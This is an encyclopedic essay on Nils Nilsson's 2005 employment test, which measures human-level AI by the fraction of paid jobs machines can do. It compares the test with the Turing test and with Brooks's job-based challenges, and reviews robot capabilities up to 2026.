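# The employment test: judging human-level AI by the jobs machines can do

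## How human-level AI was judged before 2005

The employment test judges whether machines have reached human-level artificial intelligence by listing the jobs that people do for pay and counting how many of them machines can do acceptably. The American computer scientist Nils Nilsson (1933–2019) proposed it in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Nilsson (2010) restated the idea in his history of the field, writing that to succeed, programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans".

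Nilsson had worked on AI for more than forty years by then. After a Stanford doctorate in electrical engineering, he spent twenty-three years at SRI, a research institute in California, and then became a professor at Stanford. At SRI he helped build Shakey, a robot that perceived its surroundings and planned its own actions. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a history that Nilsson co-wrote, calls the robot a seminal contribution to AI. After spending years getting a robot to push boxes between rooms, Nilsson was unlikely to be satisfied with a test conducted by typing.

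### The goal

Human-level AI is the older name for what most people now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Nilsson described the aim as building "artifacts that can do most of the things that humans can do", meaning the things people think require intelligence. The definition is loose, since "most" could mean many different amounts, and he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about what human-level AI would be.

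The founders of the field had little doubt that human-level AI was the goal, even without an exact definition of it. John McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, rested on a conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had the same goal for their General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s. Simon said in 1957 that machines would, in the foreseeable future, handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and in 1965 he forecast that within twenty years they would do any work a man can do.

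These forecasts came without a way of measuring progress. If one laboratory had a program that proved theorems and another had one that played decent checkers, nobody could say how far along the field was, because nobody had written down what human-level AI consisted of. Around the turn of the century, in *AI Rising*, a talk on AI's first fifty years, Nilsson was still asking whether the lessons of those years would be enough to produce human-level AI in the next fifty. His *Routes to the Summit* compared the goal to an unconquered peak, but for most of AI's first half-century researchers had no equivalent of a climber's altimeter, only the Turing test.

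### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing set out his test in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a question about a party game.

The game has three players. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help, and her best plan is probably to tell the truth. Then a machine takes the man's place. If, over many rounds, interrogators choose wrongly as often with the machine as they did with the man, the machine has done as well as he did at the task. Turing proposed to accept that result in place of an answer to the original question of whether machines can think.

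Most later writers simplified this into the familiar version, in which the judge talks to one person and one machine and has to decide which is which. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, an invited lecture at the main international AI conference in 1995, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford called this version the species test and Turing's literal version the gender test. They thought the literal version rather clever, because a judge who believes that both players are human will listen for signs of a man pretending to be a woman and will not think to ask the questions that expose computers.

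The numbers often quoted with the Turing test are usually wrong. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions, so the machine would fool at least three interrogators in ten. Hayes and Ford give ten-minute conversations and a machine that succeeds 70 percent of the time, which is much harder. Turing offered his figure as a prediction about computers, and his criterion for the test was how the machine compared with the man in the imitation game.

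The game is appealing as a test because the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's own sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem, and a program that relied on prepared answers would soon run out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test on this ground, arguing that nothing could win the game fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. Being able to play chess does not guarantee such a range of abilities. Any replacement for the Turing test had to be similarly broad.

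### Why researchers wanted something else

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the machine waits about half a minute before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing may have made this error deliberately or by accident, but elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game should make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since instant and perfect addition would give it away.

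So a machine can lose the game by being too good at something, and it wins by deceiving. Hayes and Ford strongly criticized this. In the Loebner competition, which began running a version of the test in 1991, the winning program sometimes mistyped a word, backspaced, and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. This clever trick had very little to do with what most AI researchers were trying to find out. Hayes and Ford concluded that to pass the species test, they would have to make "not an artificial intelligence, but an artificial con artist".

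The objection holds even if a stricter judge would see through cheap tricks. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use a wider range of color words than men do, such as "crimson" and "scarlet" where a man would just say "red". A woman does this without thinking. A man who wants to win the imitation game has to know that women do it, decide to do it too, and be ready to discuss magenta if the real woman brings it up. A machine in his place would have to make the same kind of calculation. It would talk like a woman in order to win, which is different from thinking like one. The species test has the same defect, because even a machine with every human ability would have to lie about its childhood to pass.

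The Turing test also leaves out abilities that can't be shown by typing. Turing deliberately excluded sight and touch because he thought machine vision was very difficult and irrelevant. By 1995 vision and robotics were large parts of AI research, and someone could do excellent work in either without bringing a machine any closer to passing. Hayes and Ford suspected that several subfields had drifted away from AI partly for this reason. People also don't normally judge each other's abilities by conversation, since a good roofer may be terrible at arguing.

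The Turing test's dependence on the judge is a problem of experimental design. Psychology students learn early never to build an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing, because a null result can mean either that there was nothing to find or that nobody looked hard enough. A pass in the Turing test is a null result, since the judge looked for a difference between the machine and a human and found none. The machine may be intelligent, or the judge may have asked weak questions. Deciding between these explanations requires an account of which questions test intelligence, and that reopens the debate about what intelligence is, which Turing had invented the game to avoid.

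A program's result also depends partly on when it is tested, because judges change over time. When ELIZA appeared in the 1960s, some users found its conversation quite human, though it mostly turned their own statements back into questions. By the time of the Loebner competition, judges could spot many programs at the first reply that resembled ELIZA's. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-made, informative paragraphs.

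Variation in judges' standards would not by itself invalidate the test, since examiners of every kind differ and employers' ideas of good work also shift. It is a serious problem here because the imitation game leaves only the judge's opinion, with no finished work that a second person could inspect, as they could a roofer's roof.

For anyone running a laboratory, the most practical complaint was that the Turing test did not measure partial progress. In Hayes and Ford's example, a man who fails to seem feminine in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose. This is perhaps a little too strong, since a five-minute conversation may end before he slips. But a program's score does stay near the bottom until the program is nearly perfect, and its builders can't tell from a low score what to fix.

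By 2005 researchers had other kinds of challenge that could measure partial progress. RoboCup, the robot soccer tournament, aims to produce a team of robots that can beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. Its first tabletop games took place on a ping-pong table, and its organizers make the conditions somewhat harder each year. Even a team that finishes last can learn what its robots failed at, such as finding the ball. In 2004 David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency, suggested a "cognitive decathlon", a set of separate trials for the abilities that the Turing test demands all at once. However, RoboCup covers only one game, and someone has to choose which abilities a decathlon would test.

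Hayes and Ford rejected both the Turing test and the goal of human-level AI, so they did not want a replacement test. Nilsson kept the goal but needed a different measure, and he had been gradually moving toward one in his writing for two decades.

### From a "computer individual" to an office errand-runner

In 1983 Nilsson called on the field to build a "computer individual", a system with a continuing existence. Few AI programs had one. A researcher would run a program on a problem and get a result, and the next day the program would start again from the same place. A person in a job remembers what happened the day before. That August, at the international AI conference in Karlsruhe, Nilsson also spoke about AI's impact on society, so he was already thinking about how his field was connected to other people's work.

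Twelve years later, in *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that AI had started out aiming for programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, and had then turned to "performance programs", each highly competent in one limited area. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, for example, recommended antibiotics for serious infections and could do nothing else. Nilsson claimed that the field was beginning to turn back toward general and humanlike competence.

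He wanted to keep the narrow programs as tools for the general system to use, much as people use tools. He called such systems "habile", an old word for handy or skillful. A habile system would find out what tools and knowledge were available, match them to the problem, and learn to use them. An accountant works in roughly this way when she decides to use a spreadsheet and notices that the total looks wrong. If this picture of general competence is right, another program that beats people at one narrow skill is weak evidence of it, and a better test would be to give the system a tool it had never used.

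*Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), a conference panel's statement to which Nilsson contributed, opened with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had just played a strong match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and would beat him the following year. Bart Selman, the panel's moderator, presented it as a model of how a concrete challenge can help research. It had shown that brute-force search could be far more effective than sophisticated methods that pick out promising moves, but it could only play chess.

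Selman wanted more problems that were as definite as that one and had a good chance of being solved in five to ten years. He also hoped they would serve as benchmarks, since it had proved quite hard to tell whether a piece of AI research brought the field closer to its ultimate goals.

Nilsson asked for "a robot factotum and errand-runner for a typical office building" with no special equipment for robots. He left the hardware to others, assuming roughly what was available in 1996, and thought the missing part was the software. The robot he assumed could travel down hallways, enter open offices, ride elevators, and pick up, carry and put down small things such as books and packages. It communicated through a speech synthesizer, a recognizer for words or short phrases, and a small keyboard and screen.

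The robot had to do any task that a person might "reasonably" expect of a machine with that body. It could arrive knowing how to do a task or learn it later through instruction and training, but nobody could explicitly program it after it left the factory. It also had to keep working for a year without going back for reprogramming.

Nilsson also did not require the robot to climb ladders or wash windows. It could have lapses of common sense as long as it learned from its mistakes, and the people giving it errands would have to put up with its poor grasp of English.

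Nilsson insisted on a full year because he was tired of robots that "merely hold together long enough for a quick demo" and a video. Robots in car factories and hospitals already worked for long periods, but each could do only a few things. It is harder to build a robot that can both last and handle open-ended errands. If the robot only had to work for an afternoon, its builders could get by with programming a routine for every errand they could think of. Over a year, the people in the building, who know what the robot can see and lift but not what is in its program, will ask for something its builders never thought of. He concluded that the robot would have to plan, and to learn by combining smaller routines into larger ones as it gained experience.

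The errand-runner avoids most of the complaints about the Turing test. Everyone in the building knows that it is a robot, so it gains nothing by pretending to be human. It has to see and move as well as follow instructions. People still judge it, and "reasonably" leaves them plenty of room for dispute, but they are judging whether the package reached the third floor. The challenge is no better than the imitation game at measuring partial progress, because a robot that broke down after seven months would have failed. Selman's five to ten years went by, and when Nilsson wrote his history, he still described STAIR, a Stanford robot project, as working toward the challenge.

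An errand-runner has something very close to a job, a word people often use interchangeably with "occupation" and "task". An occupation is a category of work, a job is one post within it, and a task is one of the activities that make up the job. Receptionist is an occupation, and it appears with financial examiner and computer programmer in the lecture slides where Nilsson later compared the Turing test with the employment test. The post at the front desk of a particular dentist's office is a job, and its tasks include answering the phone, booking appointments and calming down a patient who has come on the wrong day. If software takes over the booking, the dentist still needs a receptionist for the other tasks. A machine that handled everything at that desk would be doing the job, but it might not be able to work at the front desk of a hotel, which belongs to the same occupation. By these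 definitions, a robot that met the 1996 challenge would hold one job in one building.

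## What Nilsson proposed in 2005

Nilsson published the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, an article in the Winter 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, published in the same issue, Cohen (2005) found it odd that critics who thought the Turing test had put the field on the wrong track tended to ask for even broader and harder tests. Nilsson's proposal fits this pattern, since he called his test "perhaps more stringent" than Turing's and saw nothing wrong with that.

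### Jobs as a sample of what people can do

Nilsson reasoned that machines with truly human-level intelligence would be able to do much of what people can do, including their jobs. He therefore proposed requiring AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measuring progress by the "fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promotes research on future technologies, later reprinted the passage, which is only a few sentences long.

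The measure is a simple division:

progress = (jobs on the list that machines can do acceptably) ÷ (all jobs on the list)

Turing avoided defining intelligence by substituting a party game, and Nilsson avoided it by substituting employment. Paid work is a convenient sample of human ability. Jobs are numerous and varied, from dishwasher to financial examiner, and labor agencies have already listed them. Each job also has an employer who cares whether it gets done.

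The premise supports only half of a test, though. In the article's abstract, which Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote in full in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Nilsson claimed that real human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. A low score on the employment test is therefore fairly safe evidence that machines are below human level, but concluding from a perfect score that they have reached it would take some further argument. Nilsson seems to have been aware of this limit. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he wrote that achieving human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that do what people now get paid for.

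### A list from outside the field

Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, a website that the US Department of Labor ran with the state employment agencies, where employers advertised vacancies. The list was in the site's help pages for employers, who presumably used it to find the right code for a vacancy. Nilsson (2008) put the list at more than 1,500 jobs in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, his slides for a student lecture.

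He listed 22 of the job titles. AI researchers might have picked some of them anyway: computer programmer, proofreader, paralegal, financial examiner, library assistant and receptionist. They seem less likely to have picked dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard, small engine repairer, hand packer and packager, maid and housekeeping cleaner, or farm, greenhouse and nursery worker. The others are geographer, lodging manager, retail salesperson, home health aide, tour guide and escort, meeting and convention planner, procurement and sales engineer, marriage and family counselor, and assembler of engines and other machines.

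The people who compiled this list were matching workers to vacancies and had no stake in how well AI would do on it. AI researchers, by contrast, have a poor record of guessing which human accomplishment is the important one. *What is AGI?*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, collects some of their guesses. In 1958 Newell and his colleagues thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the field "within an ace" of a machine far more intelligent than any person. Deep Blue later showed that both guesses were wrong. With a list of 1,500 jobs, nobody has to decide in advance which accomplishment matters most, and a laboratory can't improve its score by leaving out jobs such as dishwashing.

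An outside list is arbitrary in its own way. Its compilers treated assembling engines and assembling other machines as one job, and Nilsson's simple fraction counts every title equally, however many people hold it. People who later rated occupations have tried various weights.

Unlike the Turing test, the fraction can measure partial progress. If machines can do 15 jobs on a list of 1,500, the score is 1 percent. If they can do 30 the following year, the score is 2 percent, and anyone can look up which 15 jobs are new. The list of jobs that machines still can't do can help builders decide what to work on.

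Each job is still pass or fail. A system that does nine-tenths of a receptionist's work but can't deal with a patient who comes on the wrong day adds nothing to the count. Within each job, the employment test therefore has the same problem as the Turing test, although 1,500 small steps are much better for measuring progress than one enormous one.

### Whether machines could do the job

Nilsson first worded the test in terms of the jobs people ordinarily do, but those jobs change. He expected many of the jobs of 2005 to disappear, as making whips for horse-drawn buggies had. The whip-makers lost their work because people bought cars, not because machines learned to make whips, so a count of jobs lost to machines should not include theirs.

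Nilsson therefore amended the test. He proposed to "finesse the matter" of whether anyone had automated the jobs and to ask instead "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". This lets a vanished job stay on the list. If somebody demonstrates a machine that makes buggy whips as well as a good whip-maker did in 1890, machines can do that job, even if there is no longer any demand for the whips.

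The amendment also deals with the problem that the score can fall when machines take over jobs completely. Suppose machines can do 300 of the 1,500 jobs, a score of 20 percent, and employers then hand 100 of those jobs over to them entirely. Employers stop advertising for people to do those jobs, and an up-to-date job bank drops the titles. Machines can then do 200 of the 1,400 jobs on the new list, or about 14 percent, although they have got no worse at anything. To avoid this, the scorer has to keep using the old list. Nilsson's later wording suggests this approach, since the "now" in "what we now pay humans to do" ties the list to a date.

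In current terms, the amendment separates capability, whether machines could do a job, from adoption, whether employers use them for it. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gives physicians as an example of the difference. It may one day be possible to automate most of their tasks, but ethical objections or social pressure may prevent that from ever happening. Employers can also cut jobs by installing machines that can't do them. A supermarket with self-checkout has fewer cashiers, but the machines don't do a cashier's job, because customers now do most of the scanning and packing.

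Nilsson thought that adoption would soon follow capability. In *The Future of Work*, a later essay for a series on the workplace, he predicted that business people would not hesitate to replace workers with cheaper and more manageable machines, and that the result would be continuing structural unemployment. This economic forecast could be wrong without changing the score on the employment test.

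The amendment makes the test harder to apply, because capability is harder to observe than adoption. An employer who keeps a machine at the front desk for three years has judged, with her own money at stake, that it can do the job, and a researcher can find evidence of that decision in the payroll records. To establish capability without adoption, somebody has to design a trial, pay for it and persuade other people that it was fair. MIRI suggested vocational exams for this purpose.

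### The reply to colleagues

Nilsson expected some colleagues, including some who were working toward human-level AI, to object that the test was "far too difficult" and that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that humans do every job on the list.

Nilsson's argument is a good reply to the people he had in mind. A researcher who believes that machines will never repair small engines can still think AI is worth doing. But she should then either stop calling its goal human-level or explain why engine repair doesn't count, since Simon had promised machines that would do any work a man can do.

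The reply is weaker against someone who asks which human Nilsson meant. People do all 1,500 jobs between them, but no one person does, and MIRI doubted that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, made the related point that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would in practice be much better at many of them, so the first machine called "human-level" might look more like a very superhuman one.

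MIRI answered its own doubt by suggesting that many unusually able people might pass all or nearly all of the exams if they could spend a whole lifetime training for each. If this is right, humans share the capacity to learn almost any of the jobs, and most learn only a few because life is short. A machine with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep would be less limited by time. Nilsson's ideas about how to build such a machine depend on the same capacity to learn.

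### Teaching instead of programming

Nilsson argued against working through the list by building a special-purpose system for each job. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that humans do.

Nilsson had long been asking for money for general-purpose machines. He recalled that in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors of his robots would ask exactly what the robot was going to do, and they were seldom happy to hear that it was "general purpose". A list of 1,500 jobs would have been a more definite answer. Meanwhile, many other researchers had turned to more specific problems. In the mountaineering terms of *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson described them as climbers whose equipment had become so useful that they left the mountain for "green valleys" of problems in biology, business and defense.

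Adams and colleagues took Nilsson's abstract as a practical statement of the goal for AGI research. They used IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to show what is wrong with special-purpose systems. People normally need only some training to work in a call center. To move Watson into call-center or insurance work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever she faced a new kind of task.

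Nilsson wanted to begin with a system that had "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", among them the ability to improve through learning. The capabilities can be both minimal and extensive if the system starts out knowing no job but has everything a pupil needs to learn one. A cook can train a new dishwasher by pointing at a rack and telling him that those go in last, but only because he can already see the rack, understand the sentence and remember it the next day.

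Nilsson acknowledged that others had made similar proposals. The best known is Turing's. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, he suggested that programmers might do better to simulate a child's mind than an adult's, and then educate it. Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, argued in 1961 that a learning system would never solve very hard problems without first working through a graded sequence of easier ones, where the methods it learned on each problem made the next one solvable. Minsky saw only two alternatives: giving the system advanced resources at the start, or relying on something like the long search of evolution. Nilsson thought Minsky was "exactly right". In his view, the field had tried both alternatives by 2010, and they had produced useful programs but not human-level AI.

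Nilsson used a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks to suggest what the pupil should be able to do before its education begins. The pupil should recognize objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, have the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and understand other people as well as an eight-year-old. No computer system had these abilities at the time, and Nilsson expected them to be very hard to achieve.

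The last of Nilsson's 2008 slides has a chart on the same theme, which he credited to Peter Hart, a colleague from the Shakey project. It compares AI's abilities at different dates to those of people of different ages. For 1970 it shows a 40-year-old diagnostician. For 2005, the year a robot Volkswagen drove itself 132 miles across the desert, it shows a 20-year-old hot-rod driver. For a future date marked only with two question marks, it shows a 10-year-old. Researchers had started with the abilities of experts and were slowly working down to those of children.

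The measure Nilsson attached to this research program suits it rather poorly. A laboratory that builds one program per job can expect its score to rise a little every year, while one that builds an educable system may score zero for a decade as it develops the system, then improve very quickly as people teach the system one job after another. During that decade, the approach Nilsson rejected would look like the successful one by this measure, and a funding agency that relied on the score would probably pay for more of it.

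### One system or many

The test's definition also allows the special-purpose approach. Nilsson wrote of "machines" and "programs" in the plural, so a laboratory with 1,500 separate programs, each good at one job, would score 100 percent. The proposal's weakest point is that it is unclear whether such a collection would have human-level intelligence.

An argument by the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes suggests that the laboratory with the special-purpose programs would never finish. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on the Turing test, Descartes called reason "a universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation. He thought a machine would need a separate organ for each action, and that no machine could in practice have enough of them to act as people do in all the contingencies of life.

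But Descartes's argument concerned everything that can happen in a life, and Nilsson's list covers only some 1,500 jobs. How well the argument protects the test depends on how much of life each trial includes. A receptionist program might get through an afternoon on prepared routines, but over a year somebody will faint in the waiting room and the power will fail. Nilsson had required his office robot to work for a full year for much the same reason. Requiring a year at each job would make the employment test much harder to pass with a collection of narrow programs.

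Some jobs may also have shortcuts. MIRI gives the example of Google's driverless car, which an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken as a sign that general AI had arrived. Google built it using what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping the roads in great detail beforehand. If enough jobs on the list have such shortcuts, the score could rise a long way with very little gain in generality.

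MIRI used the name "Kludge AI" for a system that bundles the best narrow programs, and expected it to be terrible at most tasks and superhuman at a few. Such a system would fail the employment test. A bundle that did every job on the list acceptably is a harder case. It might still be unable to use what it had learned in one area to deal with a problem in another, which is MIRI's main reason for denying that the Kludge AI is general.

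Requiring a single machine to do all the jobs would not rule out a bundle of separate programs. Turing had shown that one universal computer can do the work of any other, and Nilsson put Turing's conclusion on an early slide, that "the engineering problem of producing various machines for various jobs" gives way to the office work of programming. All 1,500 programs could sit on one computer, and the laboratory could call the result one system. If somebody then asked for a job that wasn't on the list, engineers would have to write a new program for the bundle, whereas someone who knew the job could teach it to an educable system.

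A stricter version of the test could use this difference by keeping some of the jobs secret until the builders had finished. The machine would then have to learn those jobs from the kind of training that a new employee gets. Nilsson's ban on reprogramming the office robot was a rule of this type. Adams and colleagues began their requirements for AGI with a similar rule, that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system. They allowed the system to change its own structure, even dramatically, without a programmer's intervention.

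Drexler (2019), by contrast, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a comprehensive set of AI services could itself amount to general intelligence, without any single system that resembles a mind. He started from the research and development that produces AI systems. If the services include that work, they can supply a new program whenever a new job comes up. One of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list is computer programmer, so a bundle with a good enough programmer in it could write program number 1,501 for itself. It would then satisfy the rule against outside reprogramming, and an employer might struggle to distinguish this from learning the job.

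The plural in Nilsson's definition is less of a problem at the top of the scale than lower down. A collection of programs that could do every job, including the job of extending the collection, could fairly be called general. A score of 40 or 60 percent is much more ambiguous, since it could come from one promising system that is still learning or from several hundred task-specific shortcuts. Nilsson did not settle the matter. In 2008, after reviewing programs that played games, proved theorems, recognized speech and gave expert judgments, he asked the students whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI, then moved on to the next topic.

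### What the definition leaves open

Nilsson was inconsistent about the pass mark. In the abstract he wrote of "most" of the tasks people do for pay, but in the reply to his colleagues he defended a test that covered all of the jobs. On a list of 1,500, "most" could mean as few as 751. The difference hardly matters for following progress from year to year, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to announce that human-level AI has arrived.

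The definition also put no limit on training. The Foresight Institute observed that some of the jobs take specialized training and years of experience, while an average person could start others immediately. Machines may need a different kind of preparation. The Stanford robot STAIR, for example, learned how to pick up a stapler from 2,001 pictures of staplers, each labeled with the right place to grip. Nilsson rightly reported this as an achievement, but human library assistants don't learn their job that way. If a machine needs thousands of labeled examples for every object in the building, a judge has to decide whether people are teaching it a job or using the examples to build a special-purpose system.

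The fraction also leaves out cost. A machine that proofread perfectly for a thousand dollars a page would count as able to do a proofreader's job, though no publisher would buy it. AI Impacts found it hard to estimate how much time might pass between a human-level AI at any price and one cheap enough to replace a person, even assuming that hardware keeps getting cheaper. In his history, Nilsson borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, who compared human tasks to a landscape and machines to a sea that slowly floods it. Hanson's sea rises when machines get either smarter or cheaper, while the score on the employment test rises only when they get smarter. That makes sense for a test of intelligence, but it makes the score a poor guide to when people will lose their jobs.

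The main remaining difficulty is the word "acceptably". The definition doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, and an employer, a customer and a coworker may well disagree. When the Stanford researchers tested STAIR on objects it had never seen, such as jugs, screwdrivers and rolls of duct tape, it lifted the object about a foot and held it for thirty seconds in an average of 87.8 percent of attempts. That was a good result for a robot of its day, but a restaurant would not keep a dishwasher who failed to pick up and hold about one plate in eight.

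It is also unclear which worker the machine has to match, since the best proofreader in a publishing house and the worst one still employed there both do the job acceptably in some sense. Staneva, also writing for the OECD, points out that in some occupations the passing score on a licensing exam can serve as the minimum skill needed to enter. Roofer's helpers and dishwashers don't usually take exams, so their standard is whatever their employer will accept.

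## Physical and social jobs in the test

A machine that could only work at a computer would do badly on Nilsson's list. The table sorts his 22 sample jobs by the kind of ability each mainly requires.

| Kind of work | Jobs in Nilsson's sample |
|---|---|
| Mainly physical (7) | Maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; dishwasher; small engine repairer; farm, greenhouse and nursery worker; engine and other machine assembler; hand packer and packager |
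| Mainly social (3) | Marriage and family counselor; tour guide and escort; retail salesperson |
| Mainly desk-based (5) | Proofreader; paralegal; computer programmer; financial examiner; geographer |
| Mixed (7) | Home health aide; receptionist; security guard; library assistant; lodging manager; meeting and convention planner; procurement and sales engineer |

Some of these placements are debatable, since a tour guide may walk ten miles a day and some receptionists work almost entirely at a computer. But a machine that did the five desk jobs perfectly and nothing else would score 5 out of 22, or about 23 percent, so a test limited to computer work leaves out most of the sample. Nilsson picked the sample himself, and the share of desk jobs on the full list of 1,500 may be different.

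The Turing test is conducted by typing, but Nilsson's list includes physical jobs such as washing dishes, which makes robotics part of human-level AI. Some jobs on the list also require dealing with people over a long period. A marriage counselor has to remember what a couple said three weeks ago, and sometimes has to tell one of them something unwelcome while keeping both as clients.

### A cleaner and a home health aide

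*Intelligence is not Artificial* gives the hotel maid's job as an example of a low-level job that is hard to automate because it is so "human".

When a hotel housekeeper strips a bed, she has to notice an earring or a phone charger in the sheets. She remakes it with a fitted sheet, which has no shape of its own and tends to spring off one corner as she pulls it over the next. In the bathroom she has to see soap film on clear glass, reach behind the toilet, and scrub the tap hard enough to clean it without scratching it. Emptying the trash takes less dexterity, but she has to decide whether a napkin with a phone number on it is trash. Simple robots have vacuumed floors for years, but someone has to pick things up off the floor first. She does all of this alone, with a key to every room on the floor, near guests' passports and laptops, so the hotel and its guests have to trust her.

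The Foresight Institute pointed out that this job includes the coffee test, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. MIRI traces the test to a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, also assessed household work task by task and found an order of difficulty that most people would not guess. By February 2026, robots had tidied bedrooms and made beds in homes that were not in their training data, although they often failed at the first attempt. Nobody had shown a robot lifting a trash bag out of an indoor bin and closing the bag.

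A home health aide does some of the same housework, but the client is there the whole time. Getting an old man out of bed is harder than making the bed, because he moves, he may be in pain, and an aide who grips him badly can injure him. She has to work a sleeve over an arm that doesn't bend much, and see from his face that something hurts before he says so. If he refuses his lunch, she has to judge whether he is being stubborn or getting ill, then decide whether to wait, call his daughter or call an ambulance.

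The client also has to trust the aide enough to let her undress and wash him. If he doesn't, he will probably stiffen when she lifts him, which makes the lift harder and more dangerous.

### Brooks's two jobs

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks (2018) also proposed replacing the Turing test with jobs. He chose two, caring for an old person at home and planning a complicated new workplace. Nilsson had used Brooks's list of childhood abilities, but Brooks did not mention the employment test.

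Brooks imagined the first machine as a robot that lives with an aging man named Rodney for ten or twenty years. Its purpose is physical help, not companionship, but most of Brooks's requirements involve understanding people. The robot has to recognize Rodney's relatives, friends and regular visitors even without a clear view of their faces. It has to know who knows what, so that it can whisper to Rodney's daughter at the door that he is cranky today because of a reaction to his medicine. When Rodney starts to forget nouns, it has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there".

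The robot's physical work gets harder as the man it cares for gets frailer. At first it picks things up from the floor, and it has to treat a used tissue differently from a sock. Later it cooks, helps him in the bathroom, and gets him in and out of bed, which might let him stay at home for years longer. It also has to judge when to make him do things for himself. If it notices that he has wet his pajamas and he asks it not to tell his children or doctor, it has to decide whether to respect his privacy and be able to explain its decision.

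The second machine, the services logistics planner, needs no body. In Brooks's example, it designs a dialysis ward inside an existing hospital. It has to lay out the space, choose the equipment, set staffing and opening hours, and plan for days when bad traffic delays several patients who can't safely miss their treatment. It also has to realize, without being told, that people in the waiting room will be bored and that patients and their companions may need different snacks. It then has to defend its design to the hospital and to an insurance company. Much of what the planner has to know concerns people's bodies and moods.

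Brooks added the condition that nobody had ever designed a dialysis ward before, so that the planner could not learn from thousands of examples. This is a good way to rule out shortcuts, but it makes the job harder than most people's, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. A reader commented under the essay that humans usually do new things badly at first and improve them later, and that a system that got all of this right on the first attempt would be superintelligent.

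Brooks gave no metric for either job. He thought people would have to keep challenging and evaluating the machines over many years. That would test them much more thoroughly than a pass mark on each of 1,500 jobs, but it would not give a laboratory a fraction to track from year to year.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots do best in workplaces arranged around them. Vulcan, an Amazon robot arm, picks items from storage and stows them at close to human speed, adjusting its grip for books, bottles and bags of candy. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99 percent. Vulcan does much of what a hand packer does, but it can hardly move around, works in an area closed to people, and needs human help when it can't handle an item.

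A humanoid robot has also done one part of an assembler's job. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding over about 1,250 hours at BMW's South Carolina plant in 2025. BMW's account of the pilot describes extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage in the factory.

Homes are not arranged in this way. In September 2026 Figure, which made BMW's robot, reported trials in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had been trained elsewhere to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, and they succeeded in 56 percent of the trials. The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by the Chinese outlet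 腾讯科技 (2026). Even so, a hotel would soon dismiss a cleaner who left nearly half of their tasks unfinished.

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots, mostly by writing code. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, puts language models in first and second place, ahead of every system designed for robots. But on the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees.

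Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the top system will finish nine in ten of those tasks within a year, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. The faster projection is very uncertain because it extends less than three months of data over a year.

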